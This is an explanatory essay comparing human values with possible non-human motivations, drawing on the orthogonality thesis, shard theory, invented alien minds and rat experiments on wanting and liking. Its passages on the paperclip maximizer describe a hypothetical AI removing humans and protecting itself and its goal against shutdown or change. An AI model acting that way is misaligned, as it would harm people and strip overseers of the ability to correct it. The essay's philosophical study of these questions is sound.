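# Are there any real examples of non-human motivations to compare with human values?

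## The question and what would count as an example

Motivation is the internal state that makes a person, an animal or perhaps a machine pursue some outcomes and avoid others. Most of what psychologists and biologists know about it comes from humans and laboratory animals. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added a practical reason to ask how widely that knowledge applies, because developers want to know what AI systems might come to pursue and how closely those aims would resemble human ones.

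Discussions of this question often begin with the claim that every motivational system anyone has observed belongs to a human or an animal, and that truly non-human values exist only in thought experiments. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong made a narrower claim in an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, a paper on the possible goals of intelligent machines: "Human minds remain our only real model of general intelligence". The claim about motivation has more possible counterexamples, because a system may pursue something without being generally intelligent. The obvious candidates are rats, honeybees, octopuses, companies, game-playing programs, language models and autonomous AI agents.

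### What depends on the claim

People draw two different conclusions from the shortage of examples, and the conclusions need different evidence.

One question is how different from ours a set of motivations could be. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but only because we judge difference by comparing humans with each other. Under a microscope, their brains would show the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. If we have observed only minds inside the cluster, we cannot learn from them how large the space around it is. A single well-attested motivation from outside the cluster would show that the range of possible motivations extends at least that far.

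The other conclusion is about how likely a mind produced by some new process, such as the training of an AI system, is to land near the human part of the range. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any ultimate goal. That is a claim about what is possible, so it does not answer the question. Estimating the probability requires a number of cases that arose separately, and some knowledge of how each arose. If ten thousand species fear injury because they inherited the fear from one ancestor, they count as close to one observation.

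### Terms

Research on AI and human values often leaves "values" undefined. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. The 79% is approximate because the readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper contained a definition.

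In this report, a motivation makes a system pursue some outcomes and avoid others, and adjust when the usual route is blocked or the outcome loses its worth. A value is a stable preference that ranks outcomes or actions across many situations, and humans often endorse their values on reflection. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Quintin Pope said that human values affect both which plans occur to someone and how that person ranks them. For example, someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters. An explosion that throws her body clear would also get her out, but it hardly comes to mind.

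A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to something else, as money is for most people. A motivation also has an object, which is what the system wants, and a mechanism, which is what produces the wanting. A stamp collector wants something unusual but has an ordinary human brain, while a creature with a very different nervous system may still spend its day looking for food. Calling a motivation alien is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether its object or its mechanism is far from the human one.

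Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when a high score, called the reward, follows it. A language model is a program that learns to predict human text and that developers usually train further to act as an assistant. Pope warns against inferring a system's goal directly from its training score. Training reduced the prediction error of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, but he denies that reducing this error is one of the model's goals, insofar as it has any.

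### A thermostat, a bacterium and a rat

Behaviour that looks purposeful is easy to find, but a goal doesn't always help explain it. A thermostat keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit despite cold nights and open windows, yet Bennett shows in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that saying it "tries" to do so adds nothing. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and a single causal mechanism explains both facts without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Goals begin to help explain behaviour when a system reaches the same result by several different routes that have only that result in common.

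Bacteria are harder to classify. Many swim towards food by chemotaxis. A moving cell changes direction when it senses that the concentration of food is falling or that a poison is getting stronger. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, treats this as a primitive system of values, and the things bacteria swim towards do seem sensible ones to value. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* reports that the chemicals that attract bacteria most strongly tend to be the ones they prefer to consume.

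*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* lists findings from experiments that the biologist Julius Adler published in 1969. Some chemicals that bacteria readily metabolize do not attract them, while others that they cannot metabolize do. Certain mutants are no longer attracted to a chemical but can still live on it. In these cases the cell's sensors steer it, regardless of whether the chemical benefits the cell. Natural selection has presumably matched the sensors to useful foods over many generations, but an individual bacterium cannot detect a mismatch. In some species, however, the state of the cell's own metabolism drives the movement, as *Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains. Those bacteria come closer to having a motivation, because what they do depends on what the food does for them.

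An experimenter can test the point directly in rats using outcome devaluation, as in *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*. Rats first learned to press a lever for a sugar solution. On each of the next three days, they could drink the solution freely for half an hour, away from the lever. After each session, half of them received an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea, and the rest received saline. The rats then had access to the lever again for ten minutes, but pressing it produced nothing.

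That last stage must be run without sugar. Otherwise, a rat could taste the sugar, dislike it and press less, which would show only that unpleasant consequences discourage whatever came before them. Without sugar, a rat that presses less must be combining two facts it learned on separate occasions: the lever brings sugar, and sugar is now unpleasant.

Rats sometimes pass this test. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had acquired the aversion pressed far less than rats that had not. A variant without poison helps to check whether a history of nausea simply makes rats less active. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers, each for a different food, and ate their fill of one food before the test. With both levers disconnected, they pressed less on the lever for that food than on the other, whereas a general loss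 of energy would have affected both.

Rats also fail this test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, lithium chloride gave rats an aversion to sugar pellets, and they ate far fewer of them. When the levers returned without pellets, these rats still pressed as much as the controls did and chose the correct lever for each signal. They pressed less than the controls only when the pellets returned too. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit. Someone who had watched only the training sessions would have seen a rat press a lever and eat, whether it pressed out of habit or because it wanted the pellets.

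Philosophers draw a matching distinction between response behaviour, which associations can explain, and purposive action, which calls for an explanation that cites the agent's reasons. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes this distinction as standard. It may be less sharp than it sounds, since De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that accounts built from associations can also capture decisions based on beliefs and desires. No single result settles the question for a species either. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend experimental tests of animal intentions but deny that one experiment can conclusively refute a hypothesis about them.

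### Four tests

The first question about any candidate is whether it has a motivation at all. The model for this test is devaluation, together with blocked routes and changed surroundings. A system that fails may still have a goal but lack the skill to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a language model that has to find its way across a grid. It starts with ordinary tests of ability, then changes the grid without making the task harder or easier, and also examines the model's internal activity for information about the goal.

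Candidates also differ in their independence by descent, which means how little of their motivational machinery comes from an ancestor they share with humans. A separate origin does not guarantee strange aims. Bostrom expects that even an extraterrestrial, because it evolved, would probably have motives related to food, injury, predators or offspring. Finding such motives in a creature with a separate origin would be informative, because shared ancestry could not explain the similarity.

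Machines and organizations share no biological ancestor with us, but their aims can still come from us. Independence from human data and design measures how little of a system's motivation comes from human text, human ratings or a goal that a designer chose. For example, a chess program plays to win because its designers chose that goal.

The remaining question is distance, meaning how far the objects of the motivation are from anything that people pursue. Distance has no agreed unit, so judgements will be rough. Hunger in another species is close to human hunger even if the food is different. The paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips, is very far from human motivations, and a human designer would have given it that goal.

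The paperclip example shows that a case can pass one test and fail another. The tests also matter differently for the two conclusions. To widen the known range of values, a case needs a real motivation whose object is far from what humans value, and its origin hardly matters. Estimating how often a new process produces values close to human ones also requires cases that are independent of humans in both ways.

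### How much the human case can tell us

The shortage of examples can also be an argument for studying the one we have. In the opening essay of *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series on how minds acquire values, Alex Turner and Pope argue that humans are a neglected source of evidence. Human development is the only observed process that reliably produces generally intelligent agents who care about things in the world. People come to love particular relatives whom their genes could not have specified in advance. Some care about animals far weaker than themselves. Most would refuse to press a button that gave their brain the greatest possible pleasure and killed everyone else. Some mechanism must produce these values, whether or not anyone understands it yet, and Turner and Pope would rather start from that mechanism than from a theory of ideal agents.

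Evolution plays only a small part in this argument because, according to Pope, it shaped people's goals only indirectly. It produced a learning process and a set of reward circuits, and each person's goals then formed through a lifetime of experience. Once those circuits and that experience are known, the evolutionary history adds little to a prediction of what the person will value. He also thinks that training an AI system resembles human learning much more than it resembles natural selection.

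To judge how a learner's eventual aims relate to the standard that shaped it, Pope would draw roughly 66% of the evidence from human learning, 4% from the evolution of human values, and 30% from everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology and current results in machine learning. Companies, microbes and trained programs all fall within that 30%. He calls the estimate "not very deeply considered". It is about how training shapes goals, not how varied possible values are.

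Part of Pope's case rests on numbers of another kind: there are billions of people, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, whereas the human species evolved only once. The obvious objection is that billions of humans are many samples from one design. Statistics offers a way to see how much this matters. If every pair among *n* observations has the same correlation *ρ*, their average is only as informative as the average of

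*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, eight billion people are worth about two independent cases. With 0.9 they are worth hardly more than one. Nobody knows the right figure for motivations, and the formula is only an illustration, but it shows that adding more people cannot make up for the lack of other designs.

Pope accepts that human variation covers a small and restricted part of the possibilities, but replies that evolution covers an even smaller one. He also points to people blind from birth. They lack whatever rewards depend on sight, and their visual cortex processes other information, yet they grow up with recognizably human values. So those values cannot depend on every detail of the process that forms them. This is a good argument that values are robust to changes within the human design, but it tells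 us less about what would happen without that design, since a blind child still has hunger, pain, attachment and a human family. Billions of people are a rich source for studying how rewards and surroundings turn into values, but because they share so much of the same design, they provide little more than one observation of how far values can range.

### Whether a motivation needs a body at risk

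Some candidates might fail the first test on theoretical rather than experimental grounds. Heylighen argues that values originate in self-maintenance. A living thing is a network of processes that keep rebuilding their own parts, and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for this. The process is precarious, since an organism without food dies. Some conditions are therefore good for the organism and others bad, and in Heylighen's account value begins with this difference. Natural selection then gives organisms internal stand-ins for death, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

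A language model has no such process. If the power fails, the model stops, and the data centre's staff have to restore the supply. Its goals come from its users. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed afterwards, so if the model writes that it feels anxious in one conversation, this has no effect on the next person's conversation. Heylighen concludes that such systems have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values".

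He defines values in general as systematic preferences, though, and grants that AI systems have implicit values in the sense that they favour some reactions over others. He denies that they have feelings or a drive of their own. Both matter, but a system could lack them and still steer persistently towards some outcomes.

The human case also makes it hard to treat self-maintenance as a requirement for motivation. A person on hunger strike has a strong motivation that works directly against the body's upkeep. Heylighen could answer that the capacity for such a motivation grew out of self-maintenance, which is probably true. But that only explains its origin. The motivation is real because of how the striker acts now, persisting, resisting temptation, and finding other means when the authorities block one. If Pope is right that people learn their values within their lifetimes, then having acquired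 motivations doesn't separate machines from people either. Having a body at risk is also not enough to count as having motivations. Heylighen finds a primitive value system even in a cell membrane, which lets some molecules in and keeps others out, but this is nothing like a rat giving up on a lever.

A better requirement is a stable disposition that outlasts the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. The fixed weights that Heylighen counts against language models would make such a disposition possible, because they carry the same tendencies into every new conversation. It does not matter much that a model is inactive between inputs, since a person in dreamless sleep still has preferences.

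The requirement rules out some apparent examples. *Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments in which language models acted as agents whose goal changed partway through a task. Asked at the end what their goal was, some gave a mixture, such as a portfolio that balances profit against low emissions. This mixture had some persistence, but the instructions supplied both parts of it, so it would count as the model's own only if it reappeared in a fresh conversation without them. A preference would count as evidence if it recurred across unrelated prompts, survived a change of wording and still guided action when the easiest way to satisfy it was blocked. Experiments on the choices of language models can test for these features.

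Heylighen's argument still works as a prediction about what a system would want. Hunger, fear of death and the urge to dominate rivals come from a history of competition between bodies that could die. A system without that history has no obvious reason to value survival or power for their own sake, although Bostrom points out that it might still pursue survival as a means to its other goals. If language models do have motivations, lacking a body that can die would make some of the things they want less like what we want.

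## Imagined minds with strange values

Most arguments about strange values use imaginary minds. The best known is the paperclip maximizer, a 2003 example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Given enough power, it would get rid of humans without bearing them any ill will. Their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips, and they might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips.

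Bostrom also imagines a machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants to calculate the decimal places of pi forever. All three machines illustrate the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and he argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal.

The standard model of rational choice makes the idea concrete. For each available action *a*, a planner estimates the probability *P*(*o* | *a*) of every outcome *o*. It then picks the action with the highest value of

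Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and *U*(*o*) is how much the planner values each one. More intelligence means better estimates and a wider choice of actions. *U* can count paperclips, grains of sand or human lives saved, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly valuable and pursue it. If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, no discovery could replace the paperclip goal by itself. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire for paperclips could still outweigh any motivation from moral beliefs. A mind might also plan superbly but lack whatever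 ability it takes to understand moral facts.

Such a mind's behaviour could look familiar. It would preserve itself as a means to its goal, and it would have a reason to stop others from changing that goal. Someone who saw a paperclip maximizer protecting itself might conclude that it feared death as we do.

### Pebble-sorters and baby-eaters

In his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines a species that cares above all about arranging pebbles in heaps of the correct size. Its members believe that eating, mating and trade are justified only because they help with the sorting. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct, but they agree that 23 and 29 are. A leader once declared 91 correct, and later generations scattered his heaps. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher displayed a heap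 of 19 next to a heap of 103. The sorters have not worked out that the correct sizes are prime numbers, but a reader can. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

The sorters are about to build an AI, and most of them see no danger in it. They assume that a mind much cleverer than theirs could never think a heap of 8 was correct. One reader of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* commented that a superintelligent machine would easily see that the sorters meant primes, and that people who program an AI to communicate with them will naturally give it a similar morality. The reader is probably right that the machine would recognise the primes, but it could do so without caring about them, just as human readers recognise the pattern and feel no urge to stack pebbles. Whether machines that communicate with people also pick up their morality depends on how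 machines get their goals, which we can't learn from a parable.

Yudkowsky's other invented species appears in *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella he wrote partly to illustrate points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. In its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (2009), a human spaceship meets crystalline creatures who eat most of their children. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest as they die. Their parents love them and regard the killing as a holy sacrifice.

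The ship's psychologist works out how this began. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of young at a time and raised them together in pens, but could not grow enough food for them all. Tribes that killed some of the children raised stronger survivors, and they punished any parent who hid a child or showed mercy. The emotions that enforced the killing later developed into honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe. In the aliens' language, the word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and "wrong" has the same symbol as "mercy".

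Readers disagreed about how alien this was. One thought the creatures mainly valued individual sacrifice for the group, which is a familiar value. Another replied that the benefit to the group explained how the value had arisen, but that the aliens now valued eating children. The plot supports the second reader, because the aliens chose not to change their bodies to have a single child each, even once they had the technology. They had come to value the killing for its own sake. Most humans want nothing like this, though much of the aliens' related psychology is familiar, including parental love and anger at traitors.

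### Possible and likely

A thought experiment of this kind can show that a goal is compatible with a level of intelligence. The author describes a mind that has both, and if readers find no contradiction, they have some reason to think such a mind is possible. They don't learn how often such minds would arise. A bridge hand of thirteen spades is also possible, but the odds of being dealt one are 1 in 635,013,559,600. We can calculate that figure only because we know which cards are in the pack and how players deal them, and nobody has comparable knowledge about minds.

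Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal one liked. But he thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer writes the goal into the machine. It is less helpful when goals form during training, because training may not produce the goal that is easiest to write down. A trained system may not even have a separate *U* that someone could replace, since its skills and goals develop together.

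The baby-eaters are unusual among invented minds because a reader tried to estimate how likely they were. In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, someone whom Yudkowsky addresses as Carl asked why the parents had not fed their own children in separate pens. They could evidently tell which children were theirs, since some tried to save them. In a shared pen, parents who produce more young and grow less food gain at the expense of the others, so food runs short and the tribe heads for extinction. Tribes that avoided this by punishing poor providers would end up with about as many young as they could feed, and would not need mass killing.

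Yudkowsky admitted that he had needed baby-eating aliens for the story and had worked out their evolution afterwards. He still thought they were defensible as fiction, because worker ants police each other's breeding even though they are not perfectly related, and group selection has produced cannibalism in the laboratory. But if someone asked him about real life, he would have to rethink the question from scratch. Carl concluded that "there is no contradiction, but there is a probabilistic surprise", and recommended inventing something slightly different from what is common on Earth, much as Darwin did when he imagined humans reared like hive-bees.

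We can't test an invented case against evidence much further than that exchange did. Carl could draw on what biologists know about parental care and shared resources because the story included an evolutionary history. The paperclip maximizer has none, so there is nothing comparable to check.

### Whether a goal has to make sense

Some philosophers would say that even the claim to coherence goes too far. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe considers someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything; he just wants it. She thinks a serious listener would keep looking for what he finds desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he enjoys it, or he would like to have something of his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, it is no longer clear what he means by "want". The paperclip maximizer seems to be in the same position, since it does not use its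 paperclips to hold paper together and nothing in the description suggests that it enjoys them.

Donald Davidson reached a related conclusion by thinking about translation. Suppose a stranger says the same word every time it rains. An interpreter can take the word to mean "rain" only by assuming that the stranger notices the rain and has true beliefs about it. Davidson thought that understanding anyone requires assumptions of this kind. We have to find them consistent, mostly right about the world and, as he put it in "Mental Events" (1970), "a lover of the good", all by our own standards. If no such interpretation works, we have no grounds for saying that a creature has beliefs or desires at all. We could not, then, recognise an utterly alien mind as a mind, and Davidson would probably say that it was not one.

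His requirement applies to a mind as a whole, so it threatens the paperclip maximizer less than it first appears to. The machine would share most of our beliefs about steel, electricity and how people react to danger, and many of our instrumental goals, such as getting energy and materials. An interpreter could use this agreement to identify the one final goal we don't share. The argument is stronger against a creature that agreed with us about almost nothing.

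Anscombe's own account also leaves room for a reply. She wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and a machine could try hard to get mud. Suppose it digs for mud, buys some when digging fails, and stops trying to get the brown stuff in a saucer when someone shows it that the stuff is paint. The machine has a motivation in the sense that matters for predicting its behavior, even if nobody can see the appeal of mud.

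### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Another kind of reply is to describe a strange character in enough detail that he begins to make sense. The test case is a man in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as anyone would. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom points out that the man could still be extremely intelligent, because he might be excellent at predicting and planning.

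Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The philosopher Richard Chappell summarises and criticises her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street begins with a complication in the original story. If the man cares about his pain once Tuesday comes, he will book a painful operation on Monday for the next day and then try to get out of it on Tuesday, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week.

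She therefore imagines someone more consistent, called Indy. Perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history, Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but hardly suffers from it, and he is just as relaxed about Tuesday's pain on other days. Indy no longer seems obviously irrational when we picture him in this much detail.

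Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So he may be responding to how the pain feels rather than to the date. To test this, Chappell imagines a machine that can give Indy either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. He would feel the Tuesday suffering in full, because the machine would, if necessary, make him believe it was Wednesday so that his detachment did not help. Someone who was truly indifferent to Tuesdays would still choose Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is trying to minimise his suffering, like most people, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

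This separates two motivations that usually lead to the same behaviour, as devaluing the sugar does for a rat at a lever. Street's background story makes Indy intelligible, but it does so by giving him an ordinary aim. He wants to avoid suffering, as we do, and the strange part is the weekly cycle in the mechanism. The character with the strange aim is the one who chooses agony on Tuesday, and Chappell finds him as irrational as before.

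An irrational preference is still a preference. The man would act on it, plan around it and perhaps pay to have his operation moved to a Tuesday. Chappell's judgment that the preference is irrational gives no reason to doubt that someone could have it. So the demand for intelligibility does not rule out strange final goals, but it points to a bias in any search for real examples. People notice a motivation more easily when they can see its point, so they are likely to overlook the strangest ones or mistake them for errors.

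### The paperclip maximizer as a utilitarian

In an essay from *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, his series on artificial general intelligence, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that the paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian. A total utilitarian holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. In the formula for rational choice, *U* is the number of paperclips for the machine and total well-being for the utilitarian. Both would ideally fill the universe with one carefully optimised thing. Writers call the utilitarian version hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so an all-powerful utilitarian would, at least in theory, also have a reason to replace them.

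If Carlsmith is right, the paperclip maximizer, the most famous alien mind in this literature, has values structured like a human moral theory, total utilitarianism. But very few humans live by that theory. Most people want many different things, get tired of some of them, and care more about their own friends than about the total welfare in the universe. The maximizer's goal is also still far from theirs. Carlsmith grants that the worry about AI extends to goals with other structures, such as curing cancer or a mix of odd aims that training happened to instil.

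He adds a thought experiment of his own, about a group of people who mainly want to spend their money on paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they stack the boxes neatly in their backyards. Their neighbours would have little more reason to worry about them than about stamp collectors. The original machine is frightening because it pursues its goal without limit and without respect for anyone else's life or property. The strangeness of a goal therefore doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, and even the pursuit of something as familiar as pleasure can be.

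Carlsmith's comparison shows a general weakness of invented examples, which is that they tend to change one thing about humans and keep the rest. The pebble-sorters have philosophers, cynics and great leaders. The baby-eaters have friends and a scientific method. A story with nothing familiar in it would be hard to follow, and *The Baby-Eating Aliens* contains a joke about this. The aliens write science fiction too, and nearly all the foreign species in it eat their children so that readers can empathise. Real minds don't have to be easy to follow, so they could differ from ours in several ways at once, including some that no author has thought of.

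### What evolution would do elsewhere

Biology might narrow the possibilities for minds that evolved. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection is the only process that can produce complex life anywhere, and that it is predictable enough for us to say something about the results. He draws on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. Animals on another planet would also have to move, find food and deal with rivals. Kershenbaum expects them to communicate, and to cooperate and compete in ways we would recognise, because the game theory behind these behaviours does not depend on the planet. Bostrom similarly thinks an intelligent social species might be loyal to its own group, resent members who take without contributing, and perhaps care about its reputation.

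An entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts both of Yudkowsky's stories, takes the opposite view, that an alien will very probably have alien values and that the range is even wider for minds that did not evolve. It gives no evidence for the probability. Carl's view is more interesting because he had argued so hard against the baby-eaters. He thought their particular history was unlikely but suspected that evolution could take many other paths to values at least as abhorrent.

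The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because whether a motivation looks human depends on how finely one describes it. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky makes fun of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, but it depends on the mind of whoever is looking at her. A real monster might well feel sexual desire, as Kershenbaum's argument suggests, but it would desire other monsters. Similarly, the baby-eaters cooperate, punish cheats and look after their tribe, and a zoologist could have predicted all of that without predicting that they eat their children.

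Nobody has been able to test either view, because nobody has observed an animal from another planet. Convergent evolution on Earth provides some evidence, since distant lineages separately evolved eyes, wings and societies. But all those lineages share an ancestor, so they have the same genetic code and much of the same cellular machinery. Their similarities can show that natural selection often reaches similar results from that starting point, though we can only guess whether it would do so from a different one.

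## Rats and the motivations mammals share

Rats are real animals whose motives experimenters can test, so they don't have the main weakness of invented minds. They also have motivations in the full sense, because a rat will often stop working for a food that has since made it ill. But rats and humans both descend from a small mammal that lived perhaps 75 to 90 million years ago. If rats inherited most of their motivational mechanisms from that ancestor, they are a simpler version of the human example and add little to it.

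### Panksepp's seven systems

Much of the evidence for shared motivations comes from Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in mammals for almost fifty years. His 2011 paper *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* describes seven emotional systems that he believed all mammals share. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. SEEKING drives an animal to explore and to look for food and other resources. RAGE makes it attack, FEAR makes it freeze or flee, and LUST makes it court and mate. CARE attaches parents to their young. PANIC/GRIEF makes a young animal cry when it loses its mother, and PLAY makes juveniles wrestle and chase each other.

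Panksepp relied mainly on electrical stimulation. An experimenter implants a fine electrode deep in the brain, passes a weak current through it and watches what the animal does. Biting might be a mere reflex, so the experimenter then lets the animal control the current. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes how Panksepp did this for his dissertation. Stimulation made some rats attack another rat in a fury and made others give a mouse a quiet, predatory bite. The rats worked to switch off the current that produced the fury and to get more of the current that produced the quiet bite. Researchers later attributed the quiet bite to SEEKING.

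The sites that produce these effects lie below the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that is large in humans. Rats that lose their neocortex soon after birth can still grow to nearly normal weights, groom themselves and play. In one group, six of eight females without a neocortex raised their litters. Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch two young rats for half an hour and say which one had lost its cortex. Most picked the intact rat. A much smaller injury to one part of the thalamus, which is deeper in the brain, reduced pinning by 73%. Pinning is when one rat holds another down during play.

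Humans show some of the same pattern. Children born without a cerebral cortex smile, laugh, fuss and cry at appropriate moments. According to Panksepp, people stimulated at the corresponding brain sites report emotions that generally match the animals' behavior. If he was right, rats' basic motivations and ours depend on the same inherited brain systems.

### Whether the seven systems are natural kinds

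Panksepp thought that his seven systems were natural kinds, categories whose boundaries exist whether or not anyone draws them, such as gold and lead. Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues replied in *Of Mice and Men* (2007) that this was still a hypothesis. They accept that electrically stimulating the brain can produce pleasant or unpleasant states, but they found the results too varied to reveal seven separate circuits. Stimulating what seems to be the same place in two animals often produces different behaviour, and the effect can depend on an animal's temperament or on the rank of the others in the room.

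The neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein and his colleagues made rats eat without making them want food, by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus. The stimulated rats ate food pellets but not the same pellets ground into a mash, which a hungry rat will also eat. When the pellets were taken away, some rats drank or gnawed wood instead, and they kept doing so after the pellets came back.

The human results are also less consistent than Panksepp suggested. Halgren and colleagues stimulated the temporal lobes of 36 patients 3,495 times. Only 267 of these stimulations, fewer than 8%, produced any mental response, and 35 produced reports of emotions such as fear or anger. The type of experience depended more on the patient's personality than on the electrode's position. This is a fair test of claims about the amygdala, which is in the temporal lobe, but most of Panksepp's circuitry runs through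 the hypothalamus and midbrain. Other studies of the temporal lobe have found more consistent responses. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites work by Meletti and colleagues in which fear made up 84.4% of the emotional responses, mostly after stimulation of the amygdala and hippocampus.

Panksepp (2007) argued that mammalian brains produce more than two types of emotional feeling. Rats can tell stimulation in the hypothalamus from stimulation in the septum, another deep region, which suggests that the two feel different. But even Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to him, say that nobody yet knows how many distinct feelings there are. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the short list of emotions and instead classifies them by the reward or punishment involved and the actions available.

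Both sides of the dispute think rats and humans share some of the machinery behind their motivations, so the rat is not an independent case. Panksepp thinks they share machinery for about seven kinds of motivation. Barrett and colleagues think they share a more general system that produces pleasant and unpleasant states, and that humans use concepts to turn those states into what they call anger or sadness. The human cortex also has far more direct connections to the brainstem and spinal cord than a rat's does, so a circuit found in both species may work differently in each. That would make the rat a worse guide to human emotion, but its motivations would still share an origin with human ones.

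### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, two neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, found that the rat brain separates wanting something from liking it, which people treat as nearly the same in everyday speech. They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull that a reward, or a sign of one, exerts on an animal. This pull need not involve a conscious wish.

Researchers could measure "wanting" by how hard a rat worked, and they measured liking by watching its face. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar water and gapes at a bitter taste, and human babies do much the same. The researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain regions thought to produce pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube. Yet they still licked their lips as often as normal rats when the researchers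 put sugar water into their mouths.

In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge did the reverse by injecting amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. When a signal that had previously come with sugar appeared, these rats pressed the sugar lever much more than usual, but sugar produced no more lip-licking than before. Liking seems to depend on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains.

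Evidence from people suggests the same, although it relies heavily on self-reports. Marco Leyton and colleagues gave cocaine users a drink that temporarily lowers dopamine. It reduced their craving for cocaine but not the euphoria they got from taking it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate or increase dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that addictive drugs leave some people's dopamine systems oversensitive for a long time, so that they "want" the drug more without liking it more. Consistent with this, Boileau and colleagues found that repeated doses of amphetamine increased the amount of dopamine that people's brains released (cited in *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence*).

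Rats and humans therefore seem to share the mechanism of "wanting", and even honeybees use dopamine when they seek food. What an animal wants is much less fixed than the mechanism. Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to turn away from it. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that created a severe need for salt, a need the animals had never felt before. The rats now approached the lever and nibbled it, although the salt had tasted unpleasant every time they had tried it.

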